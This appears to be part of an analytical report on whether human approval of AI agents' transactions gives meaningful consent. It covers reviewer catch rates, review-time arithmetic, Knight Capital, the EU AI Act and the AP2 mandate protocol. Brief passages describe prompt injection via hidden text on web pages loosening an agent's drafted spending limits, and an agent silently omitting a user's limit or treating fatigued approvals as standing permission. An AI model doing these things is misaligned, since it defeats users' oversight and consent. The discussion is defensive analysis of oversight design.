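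A second group of 44 people saw only ten prompts, because an AI model had approved eight actions for them. Those prompts still included all seven unnecessary actions, and the group approved 46% of them. Cutting the number of prompts nearly in half did not make people stricter, at least in a session this short. A third group set standing rules in advance and saw 11 prompts on average. Its members approved 67% of the unnecessary actions that their rules sent back to them. Yan warns against concluding that the rules made people more permissive, because the rules determined which requests they saw.

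Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that let through the most. Users' satisfaction with a prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether it protects them.

### Maybe the requests were harmless

A high approval rate may simply mean that agents mostly ask to do reasonable things. Users would be right to approve every request from an agent that did its job perfectly. Anthropic accepts that most of Claude Code's prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

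The approval rate alone doesn't show how well people review requests. If three in every hundred requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who refused three at random. The planted command is a better test because everyone should have refused it, and most testers didn't.

The two Anthropic figures are hard to reconcile. If real users caught only 13.6% of bad requests and refused nothing else, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of all requests were bad, which is hard to believe. So either real users catch more than the testers did, or they often refuse harmless requests because they want the agent to do something else. Both are plausible, and in either case the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how well people spot danger.

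If nearly all requests are harmless, a reviewer can be right 99.9% of the time and still offer very little protection. For example, a hypothetical developer who answers 100 prompts a day, of which one in a thousand is dangerous, would see a dangerous request about every ten days. If the developer noticed dangerous requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would approve about 31 of the 36 that arrive in a year.

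A reflexive click isn't consent, even if the outcome happens to be good. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what someone wants, because they may only reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from fifty hurried approvals to stop asking would be treating fatigue as standing permission.

If most requests are harmless, there is reason to stop asking users to approve most of them. Browser users took malware warnings seriously, apparently in part because those warnings were rare and nearly always accurate. An agent that asks before every routine step gives its user no such reason to take the next prompt seriously.

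### Many steps or one plan

An agent can ask users to approve each step or a whole plan, and Claude Code does both. Users reject 3% of its requests for individual permissions but 39% of its plans. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

There are good reasons to expect this. A plan arrives before the agent has done much work, so changing direction wastes little. It is written in ordinary language and shows how the steps fit together. A permission request interrupts work already under way, and refusing it may hold up the whole task over one detail.

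The figures don't prove it, however, because rejecting a plan often means something different from refusing a command. A user may reject a plan to improve it, then approve the next version a minute later. Plans may also contain more to object to than a single command, and the people who ask for plans may be more careful or have harder jobs. Anthropic reports no test in which it planted a dangerous step in a plan. The 39% shows that people are willing to push back on plans, but not that they would spot a bad clause in one.

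Developers' reasons for intervening fit this pattern. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Users seem to be better at noticing that an agent is working on the wrong problem than at spotting a single harmful step in otherwise correct work, though they may just encounter the first kind of mistake more often.

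An agent may not know at the start what the user most needs to hear. If it presents its plan for the internet contract before it has looked at any offers, it can propose to "compare ten providers and choose the cheapest under $50" but can't mention the rise to $61. The user would approve a method without having seen the contract it leads to. Asking for approval less often also makes each answer matter more. A person who likes nine parts of a plan may accept the tenth too, as they might with a long list of cookie purposes.

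A checkpoint in the middle of the task may work better. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end. This preference doesn't show that intermediate confirmation leads to better decisions, but the timing makes sense for a contract. The agent could work without interruption until it had compared the offers, then show the user one page with the provider, the price in each year, the length of the term and the renewal date. The user would also need a say in who receives their address before the agent starts.

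Zhong and colleagues propose letting users review an agent's file changes after it finishes. Their system holds the changes in a temporary state until the user has seen them all and keeps or discards the result. The agent still needs permission before it accesses sensitive files. In tests on 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. This approach suits actions that the user can undo, such as filling a shopping basket, but not signing a contract or sending an address to ten companies.

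Wherever the main checkpoint falls, the agent has to ask again if things change. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent did more than they requested, 59% wanted it to check with them when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. If a user approves a price increase from $45 to $61 and the provider's final page shows $69, the earlier approval doesn't cover it. A new prompt about that one difference gives the user something specific to judge. Because it is an exception, it also reaches users before they get used to tapping "approve" on a run of routine requests.

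## Whether human review can keep pace with machine-speed transactions

Per-transaction review is the rule that a person must check and approve every agreement or payment individually. Confirmation of each purchase, the default in the main consumer agents, is a limited form of it. The argument against relying on it has four steps:

1. Approving a transaction is meaningful consent only if the user pays attention to it.
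2. Users pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.
3. Agents multiply requests, and they act faster than people read.
4. So once there are many transactions, reviewing every one of them cannot secure meaningful consent.

The conclusion holds at high volume, but few households are near that volume yet. A person who reviews a few well-chosen transactions can still do some good.

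### Consent without looking

People often consent to payments they never look at. Someone who pays the electricity bill by direct debit has agreed to this month's payment because a decision they made years ago covers it. Consent requires attention at some point, but not at every transaction.

That doesn't justify per-transaction review, which is supposed to obtain consent at the moment of approval. If the user taps "approve" without looking, the tap adds no consent beyond what they had already given.

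A user can review every transaction carefully and still miss a harm that arises only from several of them together. For example, a user who wants to spend at most $100 a month on subscriptions could approve six at $19 each, for a total of $114. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a review screen designed for this problem, which restates the user's request and shows what the next action would lead to when combined with earlier ones. People who used the screen understood more and decided faster than people who got the same evidence as a log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

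### Less time for each request

The evidence on whether repetition itself dulls attention is mixed. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, but the number of requests made little difference in Yan's study or the cookie-banner experiment.

Even a user who never tires has limited time for review. Someone who can spare twenty minutes a day has two minutes for each of ten requests, but only three seconds for each of 400, which is too little time to check a renewal clause.

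Professionals also do worse with less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions that AI-written submissions may overwhelm, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners were presumably as competent as before, which suggests that having less time made their reviews worse.

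*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply. It compares two hypothetical guards, programs that decide when an agent must stop and ask, one of which asks five times and the other three hundred. The second guard appears to provide more oversight, but its questions about routine actions use up the attention the reviewer needed for the one dangerous action. The paper's model assumes that reviewers tire, so this result isn't evidence that they do.

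Reviewers may not notice that they are falling behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks, which didn't produce the evidence needed to expose the defects.

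### How many transactions agents make

Agents that buy from other machines make the most transactions. An agent may want to pay a cent for one stock price or a few seconds of computing, but cards are poorly suited to such small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) points out that Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments is 2.9% plus 30 cents.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed a protocol called x402 that avoids the fixed fee and doesn't require a person to take part in the transaction. A server answers the agent's request with a price, the agent signs an authorisation to pay in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and an intermediary records the payment on a blockchain.

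Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, between September 2025 and June 2026, totaling $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. But 85% of the payments were fictitious or moved money within a cluster of linked accounts. Three accounts paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. Operators have a reason to inflate the count, since services with many transactions do better in public rankings, and doing so costs them almost nothing because the intermediary pays the blockchain's fees.

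From January to June 2026, after the biggest of these campaigns had ended, the count was about 145,500 a day. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million over 109.6 million x402 payments since May 2025, or about 14 cents each. The average has probably fallen since. Cryptopolitan (2026), a trade newsletter, put it at just under 4 cents on 17 August.

Reviewing 145,500 payments at 30 seconds each would take about 150 people working eight hours a day. These payments come from many payers, so no one person would have to review them all, but a single busy agent could easily make more payments than its owner could review.

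Software developers already get too many approval requests, but for shoppers this is still only a prediction. Some users in the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues turned off approvals because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Most other people get far fewer, and even the internet contract would produce only 23 requests. Companies also tend to limit how long agents run without human intervention. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 86 systems in use across 26 fields found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

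Speed is a separate problem from volume, and it already exists. In the DRCF's example, an agent compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost at once, which leaves the user little time to review the purchase even if the agent makes only one a month. A pause before payment solves this for a single purchase, but a user whose agent makes 400 purchases would need 400 pauses.

### The arithmetic of 400 agreements

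Checking *n* agreements a day, each taking time *t*, requires *n* × *t* of review time. Naito writes the corresponding limit for institutions as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the volume of items, *L* the reviewer's time per item and *C* the time available. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis because nobody has measured the quantities for a real patent office or court. For one person reviewing agreements on a phone, the limit is closer to simple arithmetic.

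If a user's agents made 400 agreements a day, including small payments, renewals and permissions to use data, checking each one for 30 seconds would take the user 3 hours 20 minutes a day.

If the user can spare only twenty minutes a day, they can review 40 of the day's 400 agreements, leaving 360. After thirty days, 10,800 agreements are waiting, which would take 90 hours to review. The queue keeps growing as long as agreements arrive faster than the user can review them.

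Because requests arrive in bursts, delays begin before the reviewer reaches full capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average checking time, where ρ is the share of the reviewer's available time spent checking. With 30-second checks, the average wait is 30 seconds when the reviewer is busy half the time and nine and a half minutes when they are busy 95% of the time, by which point some prices will have changed.

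Of *n* agreements, an average of *n* × *p* × (1 − *d*) are bad and get through, where *p* is the share that are bad and *d* is the share of bad ones that the reviewer catches. Suppose that *p* is 0.5%, so that two of the 400 are bad, and that the user catches 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did. On average, about 1.7 of the two bad agreements get through, after more than three hours of work.

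The user also sees only the bad agreements they catch, about 0.27 a day, or one every four days, and might reasonably conclude that the agent seldom goes wrong. Naito makes a similar point about institutions, which can respond only to the errors they detect.

Now suppose software picks out ten agreements that include 90% of the bad ones, and the user reviews only those. Yan's participants, who had few requests to review, refused about 60% of the unnecessary requests, so let *d* be 60%.

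| | Review all 400 | Review ten flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 30 seconds each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Bad agreements the user sees | 2 | 1.8 |
| Share of those the user catches | 13.6% | 60% |
| Bad agreements that get through | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The lower figure depends on the user reading a short list more carefully. If they still caught only 13.6%, slightly more bad agreements would get through than under full review (1.76 instead of 1.73), though the review would take five minutes. They need to catch just over 15% of the bad agreements on the short list to match the result of reading all 400.

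The 60% catch rate may be too high. The people in Yan's experiment who saw ten prompts refused 54% of the unnecessary actions, and at that rate about one bad agreement a day would get through. Reviewers might catch even fewer, because most prompts in the experiment were for unnecessary actions, compared with about two of the ten here, and a renewal clause in small print is harder to catch than an unrequested lounge pass.

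Choosing the right ten agreements to review is even harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 400 agreements, that would mean 157 or 118 reviews, far more than ten. A buyer therefore can't tell from accuracy alone how much checking an agent will need. Still, if reviewers catch 60% of the bad agreements on a short list, the list needs to contain only 23% of all the bad agreements to do as well as full review.

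### When a check is worth its cost

Without review, the expected loss on a transaction is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the transaction is bad and *L* is the loss if it is. With review, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* plus the cost of the check, where *d* is the probability that review catches a bad transaction. Review therefore saves money on average when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than the cost of the check.

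At $36 an hour, the wage that Farronato and colleagues used for cookie banners, a 30-second check costs 30 cents. Checking an agreement picked at random from the 400 is worth that only if a bad one would cost the user more than about $441. For one of the ten flagged agreements, of which 18% are bad, the threshold is $2.78.

Most very small payments aren't worth having a person review. The direct loss from a 32-cent payment can't exceed 32 cents, so a review that costs 30 cents would barely be worthwhile even if every payment were bad and the reviewer caught them all.

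The result is different for the internet contract. The price rises to $61 a month in the second year, which puts that year's total $132 over the user's limit of $50 a month. If one such contract in twenty has a bad surprise like this and the user would spot 60% of them, a check is worth $3.96 on average. That covers just over six and a half minutes of the user's reading time.

The DRCF wants clear thresholds for when an agent must get a person's approval, and this rule is one way to set them. The simplest threshold is an amount of money, which can greatly reduce the number of checks when a few large payments make up most of the value. Ling and colleagues studied all 140 million transfers on Base that used the same type of authorisation as x402, and found that the 0.04% above $1,000 made up 89% of the value. One person spending 30 seconds on each could check a day's worth of these, about 205,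 in under two hours. Checking every transfer would take over 4,000 hours a day. Many of the large transfers probably had nothing to do with agents, so the figures show how uneven payments can be but don't measure what a typical agent spends.

The rule doesn't account for the good transactions that reviewers refuse. Yan's participants turned down 6% of the actions their tasks required, and at that rate a person reviewing 400 agreements a day would refuse about 24 good ones. A user can add these refusals to the cost of a check, but it is harder to put a price on giving a home address to ten companies or losing the right to go to court. A dollar threshold would let through agreements with terms like these, even though they are the ones someone might want to see.

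The rule also treats transactions as independent, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. A one-cent overcharge isn't worth anyone's time, but a million of them cost $10,000. Reviewing a sample can work well here, because a user who notices one overcharge can stop the rest, but limiting the total amount charged is better still.

More accurate agents would weaken the case for checking every agreement. If the share of bad agreements halved, the loss needed to justify a random check would double to $882. Total harm might not fall, though, because if users responded by making three times as many agreements, the number of bad ones would rise by half.

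### Slowing the agent down

An agent can wait for the user's review, and for some agreements the delay does little harm. A twelve-month internet contract, for example, can usually wait until the evening. The agent could also present the day's decisions together, which would interrupt the user less often but leave just as much to read.

Users have more control over their review workload than patent offices do. Naito's argument is about institutions that must accept work from anyone, and it excludes places like hospitals, where a fixed medical staff uses AI on a caseload the hospital controls. A user decides how many tasks to give an agent but has less control over how many offers other companies' agents send back.

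Limiting the number of transactions that need review also helps more in the long run than reviewing them faster. Naito shows that if the workload grows by 30% a year while review capacity stays constant, doubling that capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload. Better review screens and quicker summaries are worth having, but a growing workload eventually exceeds the capacity they add.

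Slowing an agent down for human review makes it less useful. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the burden of oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself. An agent that needs a one-cent piece of data to continue can't wait for its user to finish dinner and approve the purchase. When tickets or discounted rooms are scarce, a user whose agent pauses will lose them to users whose agents don't.

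### What an unread prompt is good for

Approval prompts have uses apart from consent. A fingerprint check makes it harder for a thief, or an agent that has misread its instructions, to spend money unnoticed. A record of what the screen displayed can settle a dispute about whether the user saw $45 or $61.

The company that runs the agent will usually hold the record of the user's approvals, and may use it to argue that the user accepted the risk. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without having real control over it. The term would fairly describe a user blamed for approving their 380th request of the day.

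A prompt also gives the user a chance to stop the agent, which is valuable even to people who rarely use it. But the user needs to be able to see that something is wrong, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details available to users as dense, lengthy and rapidly generated. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may also fail once an agent has done something irreversible, such as sending out an address.

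### Four million orders in 45 minutes

Stock markets faced this problem long before shopping agents did. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through faulty software, according to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013). In 2005 Knight had moved some code in its order-routing system, which broke a function that Knight no longer intended to use but had left in the program. In July 2012 Knight installed an update incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the broken function. The router no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

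In 2012, Knight Capital's automated order router sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Someone reading one order a second without sleep would have needed 46 days to review them all.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the loss, because one of the firm's systems sent them 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

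The SEC faulted Knight for inadequate automatic controls, not for failing to have a person approve each order. The agency's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to put automatic controls between their systems and the market, including ones that block orders that would take the firm past preset financial limits. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders that left the router with the orders that had entered it. Such a check could have exposed the fault within moments. Knight also hadn't connected the account accumulating the unwanted shares to automatic controls on the firm's total exposure. It paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule.

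EU rules from 2017 take a similar approach to algorithmic trading. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send to the market. After a trading strategy has been executed a set number of times, the system must shut it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Such a price limit would have stopped the trades in the *Quoine* case.

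Under these rules, software still tests each order. People set the limits, test the system and handle the exceptions, which are few enough for them to examine. Even with trained staff and large sums at stake, the securities industry gave up on human review of each order and focused on limiting what the system can do.

This precedent is limited. The market access rule was already in force when Knight's software failed, so requiring controls doesn't guarantee that they work. Trading losses are also easy to cap because they can be totaled in a single currency. A similar cap can keep a household's spending within a budget, but it can't detect an arbitration clause. Brokers also have compliance departments, whereas consumers would need someone else to build and test the controls, most likely the agent's provider, the bank or the payment company.

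### Laws that require a human overseer

Lawmakers have often required a person to oversee automated systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do what the policies require, in part because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a human is nominally in charge.

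Article 22 of the GDPR restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, which gives an organisation a reason to add an employee who signs off whatever the machine recommends. Green has connected this problem to workload. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then have a say. Green writes about officials who make decisions about other people. Users who review their own purchases may do better, because they know what they want and lose their own money if they are careless, but their time is limited too.

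The best-known current requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The measures must fit the system's risks and autonomy. The Article does not generally require people to review each transaction. It requires them to confirm each result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. In those cases two people must confirm the result, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

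Regulators could test empirically whether oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button. An experiment could estimate *d* by planting bad cases among ordinary ones, at the pace of a normal working day, and counting how many the overseers catch.

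The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ordinary shopping isn't among the high-risk uses, so Article 14 won't normally cover an agent that signs its user up for broadband.

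Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the requirement unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely.

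## Authorisation given in advance

Standing authorisation is permission that a user gives once, within stated limits, for later actions they will not see individually. A direct debit is an everyday example. With a software agent, the user reviews one set of limits instead of 400 agreements a day. Brokers similarly set caps on their trading systems instead of approving every order.

Blanket consent lets an agent do whatever it judges best. A careful user would instead limit the purpose (home internet and nothing else), the counterparty (four named providers), the amount ($50 in any month) and the duration (until the end of January), and would keep the power to revoke permission. "Handle my bills" states a purpose but sets none of the other limits. Walmart's spending limits for agents restrict the amount and the counterparty but don't specify what the agent should buy.

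Software can check an amount or a date exactly, but a purpose is harder to check because someone has to decide, for example, whether a television package that includes broadband counts as home internet.

### When limits cover a transaction

A user who authorises any of five plans under $50 seems to have consented to whichever one the agent picks, even without choosing a particular plan, because they considered the set and were content with every plan in it. As with any specific consent, this holds only if the limits covered everything that would have changed their mind.

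Some gaps in the limits a user sets for an agent are harmless. A user may not specify a brand of router because they don't care or would rather not think about it. But a user who has never heard of automatic renewal hasn't chosen to let the agent decide whether to accept it.

Consent to a set of limits therefore counts as consent to a transaction within them if the user understood the limits, knew roughly what they left open, and could still have stopped the agent. By this test, standing authorisation suits printer ink better than broadband, because a user can limit the main things that vary between ink purchases (price, seller and quantity), but most customers couldn't list the ways broadband contracts vary.

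The test is demanding, but setting limits is more likely to pass it than tapping "approve" for the 380th time that day. Users make this decision infrequently, as Richards and Hartzog recommend, and can make it before the agent starts a task.

### Seven steps to a signed order

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is the most detailed public attempt to let shops check such limits. Google proposed it in September 2025 with PayPal and other companies. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025), written for PayPal, describes the original design, which had separate mandates for a finished shopping cart, the user's conditions and the payment. Version 0.2 has two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom.

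A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone can use the signature to check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page overrides an agent's instructions. The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model.

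AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out what happens when the user is away. Suppose the agent has already found five plausible internet plans from four providers:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that lists the plans and providers, and an open payment mandate with a limit of $50. It repeats back to the user what it intends to buy.
2. The trusted surface displays both mandates, and the user approves and signs them with a fingerprint. The mandates contain a code that identifies the agent, so no other program can use them.
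3. The user leaves. The agent goes to one provider's checkout, and the provider signs a record of the order, including the plan and the $45 price.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a fingerprint of the order, a short code computed from its contents, which would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
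5. The user's wallet compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. The price is under $50, so the wallet issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The provider checks that the order is the one it signed and that the plan is on the user's list. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the order.
7. The provider and the processor return signed receipts.

A user who stays to watch signs the closed mandates personally after seeing the final order. In either case, the mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence of what the user approved and what each firm saw. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves the procedure for settling disputes to others, and the evidence doesn't determine who pays for an error.

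The documentation's example is a $199 pair of trainers with a limit of $200. The open mandates expire after an hour, and the agent signs the closed ones within 20 seconds of the user's approval. The purchase is simple because the user has named the exact shoe and size.

### How the price rise gets through

Every check in the internet example passes, and the user still ends up with a plan that rises in price to $61 and renews automatically. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two types of limit, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight more. The table compares the most relevant of these with what a broadband customer might want to control.

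| What the user may want to limit | Limit available in version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Which firms the agent deals with | Lists of allowed merchants and payees |
| Which products it buys | List of product codes, with quantities |
| Size of one payment | Amount range |
| Total spending | Budget |
| How often it pays | Recurrence, such as monthly, up to 12 times |
| When it pays | Earliest and latest dates |
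| Price after an introductory period | None |
| Minimum term, renewal or cancellation fee | None |
| Arbitration clause or use of personal data | None |

The signed order for the trainers includes a 30-day return policy, but no limit in version 0.2 applies to it. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), which connects AP2 to a related standard for online shopping, describes the merchant's signature as proof of "the terms (price, line items)". A contract lawyer would expect "terms" to cover much more than price and line items.

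The user also can't ask for "any internet plan that doesn't renew", because the product limit accepts only a list of product codes. The agent therefore has to find suitable plans before the user signs anything. If the user leaves out the list, the agent may buy anything those merchants sell for under $50.

A mandate with a recurring payment limit would not protect the user from the price rise, because it restricts only what the agent can pay, not what the user owes under the contract. If the user let the agent pay up to $50 a month, twelve times, a thirteenth payment of $61 would fail on both the number and the amount. But the contract would still have renewed, and the user would owe the provider $61 with no payment arranged. If the provider collects the later payments itself, as subscription businesses usually do, the agent doesn't present a new mandate, so the limit doesn't apply to those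 payments.

AP2 allows a fix, because anyone can define a new type of limit by giving it a unique name, a format and a rule for checking it. "Highest price in any month of the contract" and "renews automatically: no" would be simple to write, but providers would have to include those facts in the signed order in a form that software can compare. "No unfair clauses" would be much harder, because people disagree about which clauses are unfair.

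Even a limit that the provider doesn't recognise would help. Under AP2, an unknown limit counts as failed, and the provider can ask the user to approve the order directly. A user who had set a limit on renewal would then be asked only about the contract that couldn't be approved under their limits. Asking them is a good use of their attention, provided the screen shows the renewal clause.

The provider also has a conflict of interest, since it wants to make the sale and checks whether its own offer meets the user's limits. The signed record should discourage it from approving an offer that breaks those limits, because the user could later show that it did so. The wallet checks the spending limit and has less to gain from any particular sale.

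### The agent writes what the user signs

AP2's *Agent Authorization* explains that the trusted surface guarantees that users see the mandate they sign, but that the agent writes the text. The surface runs ordinary code, which can't tell whether that text matches what the user asked for. Suppose the user typed, "Under $50 a month, and I don't want to get stuck in it." The agent could draft a mandate with a $50 limit and leave out the second half of the sentence, and the user would have to notice the omission.

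AP2's documentation requires the agent to repeat its understanding of the task so that users can catch such mistakes. This is a confirmation prompt, but it appears once per task, before the agent commits to anything. Users may skim it as they skim other prompts, and those who read it may notice a wrong number more easily than a missing limit.

The product list adds a risk, because an agent that has to find plans before drafting the mandate has already read pages that providers wrote. Hidden text on one of those pages could cause it to draft looser limits. AP2's security guidance says that limits will strictly bound the worst case if an agent goes wrong. That is true if someone hijacks the agent after the user signs, but if the hijacking happens earlier, the worst case depends on any loosened limits the user failed to notice in the draft.

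A fixed form would help with both problems. If the trusted surface always showed fields for the highest monthly price, the minimum term and renewal, the user could see any that were left blank. The wallet could also apply a ceiling that the user set directly and the agent could not edit, as with Walmart's spending limits.

The signature on a mandate may not be the user's. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the user signs with a digital credential from an issuer that shops and wallets trust. In the other, the agent's provider displays the mandate, obtains the user's approval and signs with its own key, which it must keep away from the agent. The second arrangement is simpler because users don't need a credential, but the signature then proves only that the provider reported the user's approval, which may not convince a user whose dispute is with the provider.

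Card networks are working on the same problem. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, and both companies have contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way firms coordinate around a user's permission and Verifiable Intent as portable evidence of that permission. The shop, the card network and the bank that issued the card can each check the part of the evidence relevant to them, whether or not the shop uses AP2. This helps banks, which otherwise see only a card number and an amount. But this evidence doesn't supply terms that the user's limits left out.

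### European payments while the user is away

EU law distinguishes a customer's consent to a payment from proof that the customer is the one making it. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a customer and a bank can agree on how the customer gives consent. Their contract could let the customer consent in advance to a series of payments by an agent, according to Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026). For most online payments, the bank must also carry out strong customer authentication, which requires two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a passcode; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a face.

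Authentication must also be strictly linked to a specific transaction, including its amount and payee, according to a rule cited in a question submitted to the EBA, the EU's banking regulator. An open mandate for "up to €50 to any of four providers" does not specify the exact amount or the payee. The closed mandate does, but only the agent is present to sign it at that point.

The law firm Ashurst writes that the user must authenticate when an agent initiates a payment and when it sets up a mandate for a merchant to collect payments later, unless an exemption applies. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, finds no special rules for payments by agents.

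The exemptions are narrow. The technical rules under PSD2 let banks skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, until the payments since the last check exceed €100 or number more than five. Banks can also skip it for payments to businesses on a list of trusted payees that the customer has approved, for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for some payments that their fraud systems rate as low-risk. The first three exemptions resemble small standing authorisations, with limits on amount, counterparty or both. None of these three would let an agent sign up for a €45 plan with a provider the user had never dealt with. The exemption for repeat payments could cover the remaining payments in the first year, but not the increase to €61.

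For merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), such as a subscription charge to a stored card, the customer authenticates when setting up the arrangement and not for each charge. *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, by the consulting firm Reply, suggests that agents could pay by card in a similar way if the user gave the agent explicit consent. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, reaches the opposite conclusion under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, because a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. The draft definition of an MIT also requires the customer to give the mandate to the merchant, whereas an agent's user usually gives it to the agent.

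Berryman has the better argument, because the draft regulation waives authentication only for payments made "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". The Council of the EU adopted its position on the draft on 29 October 2026, but the Parliament still has to approve it, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *The New EU Payments Rulebook (PSD3/PSR)*. PSD2 will therefore probably govern agents' payments until the second half of 2028. It doesn't define merchant-initiated payments, so Reply's suggestion is still arguable for now.

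In 2026, an EU user who wants an agent to choose a provider and pay while they are away needs a suitable exemption. Without one, they have to come back and authenticate the final amount. AP2 can handle that step because, according to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a bank, wallet or merchant can challenge a payment and send the user to a trusted screen. A standing mandate with one merchant works when the user already knows the firm, but not when the agent is still comparing firms.

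Strong authentication seems to reduce theft. Card payments that use it have around half the fraud rate of those that don't, according to a consultant quoted in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). The two groups of payments differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that authentication caused the difference. The same consultant said that around 70% of bank transfer fraud involves customers who are deceived into authorising the transfer themselves. Authentication does little to protect these customers, because it shows who approved a payment but not whether they understood what they were approving.

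The planned regulation would make permission easier to revoke. Banks would have to provide dashboards where customers can see which outside companies have access to their accounts and withdraw that access, a lawyer explains in *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR*, an interview by Ifrim (2026). In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

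### Do people use narrower permissions?

Most agents' permission dialogs offer "allow once" or "always allow". The second option can be far broader than the user realises. If an agent asks to email a brochure to a customer and the user chooses to always allow emails with attachments, the agent is also permitted to email the user's tax return to a stranger.

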